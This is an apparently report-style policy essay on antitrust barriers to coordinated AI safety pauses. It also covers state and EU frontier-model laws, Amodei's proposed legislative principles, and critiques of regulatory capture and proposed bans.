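The agencies' 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors included "safety zones" for cooperation that was very unlikely to reduce competition, for example when the companies' combined market share was no more than 20% or at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. The leading AI developers would probably not have qualified as a group. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but had not issued one by July.

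In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, said the government was considering an update to its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information. The existing guidance, from 2014, covers technical details such as the signs of an attack, not release dates or the pace of development. An update might help developers exchange incident reports without reducing the legal risk of a joint delay. Guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs or states, though courts may find it persuasive, according to Mondaq.

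A business review letter would give a more specific answer. A company describes a planned arrangement to the DOJ, which replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A reply that the DOJ does not intend to sue states only its present intention, so it could still sue later. Felstead suggests that developers may avoid asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain than before.

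Woodward said on 17 September that any frontier developer could have a meeting if it wanted one, but that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. That weakens the claim that the law was holding developers back, since they had not yet tried the simplest way to find out what it allowed. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

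The table compares the main options.

| Option | Could it protect a joint pause? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Partly, if it covered pauses | Does not bind states or private plaintiffs |
| Business review letter | Partly, for one specific plan | The DOJ can change its mind, and others can still sue |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | Possibly | Must help provide for the national defence |
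| Wider protection for joint research | Yes, if Congress added pauses | Courts would still weigh benefits against harm |
| Exemption for sharing information about risks | Probably not | Covers information and assistance, not delays |

The Defense Production Act is one of the few existing laws that can protect companies from private suits. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies, and it gives companies that carry out these agreements a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the government used it to set up an agreement to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But that agreement was meant to increase supply, and it is unclear whether one meant to delay a product would qualify.

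Informal government approval would not shield competitors from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies had no immunity for a price-fixing scheme even if officials had known of it and tacitly approved. A president's signature on the White House Accord would therefore not, by itself, protect signatories that later agreed on a joint delay.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, already requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. In the subscription example, this would reduce damages from $360 million to $120 million. However, the law excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review.

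The Law Reform Institute has drafted a separate exemption for sharing information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. It follows a 2015 law on cybersecurity and would still let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

In November, most of the unnamed antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that antitrust agencies had the expertise to weigh safety against competition.

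There is no sign that any of these remedies had been granted for AI safety cooperation by early December 2026. The DOJ published a memo on AI on 3 December, but it concerned companies' own use of AI and their compliance with existing law (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Developers that want to wait together must therefore still accept some legal risk or decide separately. Felstead considers a legal duty to stop at set capability thresholds the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, but in June he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.

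## Developers outside the standard, and the case for law

Even if competition law let developers agree to slow down, their agreement would bind only the companies that joined it. The damage an outsider can do depends on how far it is behind the members, whether anyone can download its models, and whether the members relax their own safeguards in response.

### What one outsider can undo

The outsider's lag limits how long the members can wait together, just as the American lead over China does. If the outsider is only one month behind, a six-week delay puts it in front.

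An open-weight developer publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards. The developer can't recall the weights once they have been downloaded. When members of a standard withhold a dangerous ability, they protect the public only until an open-weight model has the same ability. A delay of a few months can still be useful, for example by giving software makers time to repair the flaws that a model like Mythos finds, but nobody could prepare a population for a new virus that quickly.

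The members' response to a careless outsider can add more accident risk than the outsider does. Suppose six members each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and the outsider has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one accident is then about 11%. If the members become as careless as the outsider, it rises to about 30%.

Competitor clauses permit that kind of drop, but European officials have started to restrict them. In July 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, discussed the clauses with companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice. It said the companies could use them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). It had not yet chosen a method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

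### How far behind the outsiders are

Outside measurements roughly match Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China. Epoch AI, a research group, measures the gap with an index that combines scores on many tests of ability. In January 2026, it estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it had estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

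Epoch's two averages cover different models and periods, so they can differ even though many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Meta's open-weight models probably narrowed the open-weight gap in earlier years.

The estimates by Epoch and the institute predate the strongest models of 2026, so they are only a rough guide to the present gap. They also compare released models, so they understate the lead of a company that uses a model internally for months. But the gap in one dangerous skill can be much smaller than a general index suggests.

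Leading developers can lengthen the lag by restricting access to their strongest models. This slows competitors who rely on distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers.

### Who has stayed out

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta was not on the list. It had refused to sign in 2025, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the risks of the most advanced models, and criticized the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Its partial signature therefore makes xAI look like more of an outsider on safety than it is.

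A company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta, which declined, must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, and it loses the legal certainty that signatories get (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Signatories can also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). Under a purely voluntary standard, Meta could have avoided the obligations by not signing.

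No Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list, but Chinese companies have made safety promises at home. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what models can do and support safety research. The commitments resemble the White House promises of 2023 more than a safety framework, because they don't require a company to name a level of risk at which it would stop.

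Chinese developers could write something more specific. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk management framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But the framework Z.ai promised in Seoul is overdue. An American developer therefore has little evidence of how Chinese companies would behave as their models approached dangerous capabilities, and in an assurance game that uncertainty can be enough to keep it racing.

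### How a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A company that violates its own framework therefore breaks state law. It may change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

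New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives companies less time to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists all three as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
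|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same group | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must do | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against attack |
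| Outside check | No audit required | No audit required | The Commission can evaluate models itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. The state laws help mainly by making a breach official and letting an attorney general investigate it.

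The European fine is larger, but it depends on the previous year's turnover, so rapid growth weakens it. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A fine in 2026 could therefore not have exceeded about $280 million, while a one-month delay might cost the company $2 billion in revenue, by the earlier rough estimate. A fine in 2027 could reach at least $1 billion.

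The Commission also has a stronger power than fines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer shut out of Europe for several months could easily lose more than it gained by launching early.

The AI Act applies to some developers that voluntary standards miss. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from the rules on systemic risk. But the EU can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, or stop a company from training one in China for use there.

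By late November, enforcement had not gone much beyond the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, which Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Three policy organisations, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, pointed out in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

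### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to pause within two weeks of a failed test, and another promises to "take appropriate steps". If both take a month to pause, only the developer with the more useful promise has clearly broken the law.

There are some signs of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the documents they wrote for legal purposes separate from their main voluntary policies. Anthropic also dropped its general promise to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons for doing so, and the timing is weak evidence.

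A $1 million fine is probably too small to make a company rewrite its policy in vaguer terms. Private lawsuits are a stronger reason to do so, because a broken written promise is useful evidence for a plaintiff. But larger fines make vagueness more tempting, so a law that imposes them has to specify more of the policy's content. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover and lets the company choose its own thresholds.

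The same problem affects the risk reports that Amodei wants to make compulsory. thezvi supports the requirement but doesn't know how to specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game it too. An independent audit would help only if the auditor had something definite to check the report against.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei argued that the risks had become clear enough to move from transparency to binding rules, and compared frontier models to aircraft, which need approval before they fly. On 30 November he proposed five principles for legislation. They would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which describes them in detail:

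- Risk assessments. A company would assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when it starts to train or use the model internally, as well as at release. It would also report serious incidents.
- Testing and audits. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
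- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. It could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Pacing. An agency would set capability thresholds, and the government could block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no figures for the thresholds.

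In September he had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*. Parekh thinks the power to block training is the essay's most far-reaching idea and comes close to requiring a licence to train.

Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In June the Commerce Department had abruptly barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company, which said it got about 90 minutes' warning, couldn't check users' citizenship and so shut everyone out, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

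By the same calculation as for Anthropic's 14-day rule, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set research back 10 to 15 days if the new model made research 20% faster, and 30 to 45 days if it doubled the speed. Unlike Anthropic's own rule, the law would make the company's American rivals wait too.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, thinks the proposal is too weak. He says nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams (2026). If each new model doubled the speed of research, a company that waited 90 days would still be working twice as fast on day 91. The wait would give people time to examine the model, but only an extension or a capability threshold could stop its use after that.

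### Regulatory capture and small companies

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself at the expense of competitors. He compares a federal testing body to American driver-licensing offices, which are notorious for their queues. In a podcast quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he says models would have to wait for tests and would reach the market late.

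His economic argument is about fixed costs. If complying with a law cost $20 million a year, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend a fifth of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $65 billion would spend 0.03%. The large company might welcome the law even if it disliked the paperwork, because the law would hurt its smaller rivals far more.

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn accepts that large firms find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

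However, an exemption can bring back the outsider problem. A developer with little revenue could still train a dangerous model, especially if it copied much of the work from others. A capability threshold would cover that developer while still exempting most small companies, so it seems better than a revenue threshold for limiting a race. It would be harder to administer, though, because officials would have to test each model's capabilities, whereas they can read a company's revenue in its accounts.

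Sacks thinks product liability and customers already give developers enough reason to be careful. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic face huge claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that models that behave unpredictably do badly in the market. Amodei wants to keep full liability but does not think it is enough by itself. He is probably right about the largest disasters, because there is a limit to how much a company can lose.

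Karpf also alleges capture, but from the opposite political direction. He supports strong regulation but thinks Amodei asks only for rules that favour Anthropic, such as compulsory tests and audits that it already carries out. This fairly describes some of the proposals, but it fits the waiting period and the power to block training less well, because those would do most to slow a company that already had the best model.

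Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for its critics. In October the press obtained a draft bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. California law uses almost the same figures to decide which risks a company must plan for and report on, while the draft used them to decide when the government could act at all. The draft could also have overridden stronger state laws.

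Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that some ideas were too new to put into legal language. He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws and wanted any override of those laws to be narrow. The reply did not satisfy thezvi. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argues that a draft bill shows Congress what a company is asking for, and that this one fell well short of a strong federal standard.

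Unlike the draft, the November essay says a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised the essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. He suggested that someone write the bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports the bill.

### Losing to China

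Trump has used the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. Sacks goes further and says that if America sets up an approval process, China will win because it will not adopt the same restrictions.

The size of the risk depends on how long the rule delays American companies. If they trained two much more capable models a year and each doubled the speed of research, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each model would set them back two to three months a year. A six-month lead would then last two to three years, provided that the rule didn't change the pace of Chinese developers. An approval process with a long queue could erase the same lead in one year.

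Amodei proposes slowing China as well. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres and act against distillation. American developers could then be more careful with less risk of falling behind. These measures would also protect Anthropic from foreign competitors, so he has a commercial reason to want them. They could also make Chinese developers less willing to cooperate on safety, although he wants to pursue that cooperation at the same time.

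Kahn notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States in some areas, such as labelling AI-generated content. Those rules don't restrain the development of dangerous capabilities, but they show that China is willing to burden its own AI companies for other purposes.

### The case for a ban

Other critics think Amodei's proposals would let companies keep building something nobody should build. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulations.

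Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. A regulator who had to decide anyway could approve dangerous work.

Problems with safety tests make this objection strong. It applies most to capability thresholds and licensed testing, which depend on somebody judging a model correctly, and less to the waiting period, which would begin whatever the tests showed.

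Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can do this safely, or of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country. If so, his dispute with supporters of a ban is mostly about whether China would agree. If not, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is, which a treaty would not settle.

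### Preparing for law or delaying it

Legislators have drawn on voluntary standards. Safety frameworks began as one company's policy in 2023 and existed for two years before California made them compulsory, so the state could require documents that the main companies already knew how to write. In June 2026, less than three years after the first framework, OpenAI proposed putting the contents of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

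Amodei likewise presents Anthropic's latest measures as experiments that might lead to law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September he argued that companies should set standards together while legislation was under way, because laws take time and AI moves quickly. By November he was stressing that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If Anthropic published the results, a trial of a 14-day wait could show legislators what a longer one would involve.

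But a law based on what companies already do may require little more than that. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly independent audits and let the state sue a developer before a disaster if there was an imminent threat to the public. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own policies, became law a year later. The existing frameworks probably made the weaker law easier to pass, though we can't tell whether a stronger one would have passed without them.

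Companies can also offer a modest national standard in exchange for an end to stricter state laws. OpenAI's June plan would stop states from making their own rules once Congress adopted the federal version, and Anthropic's October draft leaned toward the same approach. The White House was already trying to limit state laws in December 2025, when Trump ordered a task force to challenge them in court, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. Since September 2026 he has also been able to point to the White House Accord as an alternative to regulation.

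The Accord does not seem to have reduced demand for a law. Before the November elections, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress and planned further legislation for January 2027, including independent testing against safety standards. Voters' worries about AI and data centres, along with a year of incidents, probably increased the pressure for a law more than any voluntary standard reduced it.

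Congress had not passed a law on frontier safety by early December, and any bill in 2027 will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Until a federal law passes, the binding safety rules for American developers will come mainly from a few states and the EU, and none of those rules requires a company to wait because its rivals are waiting.
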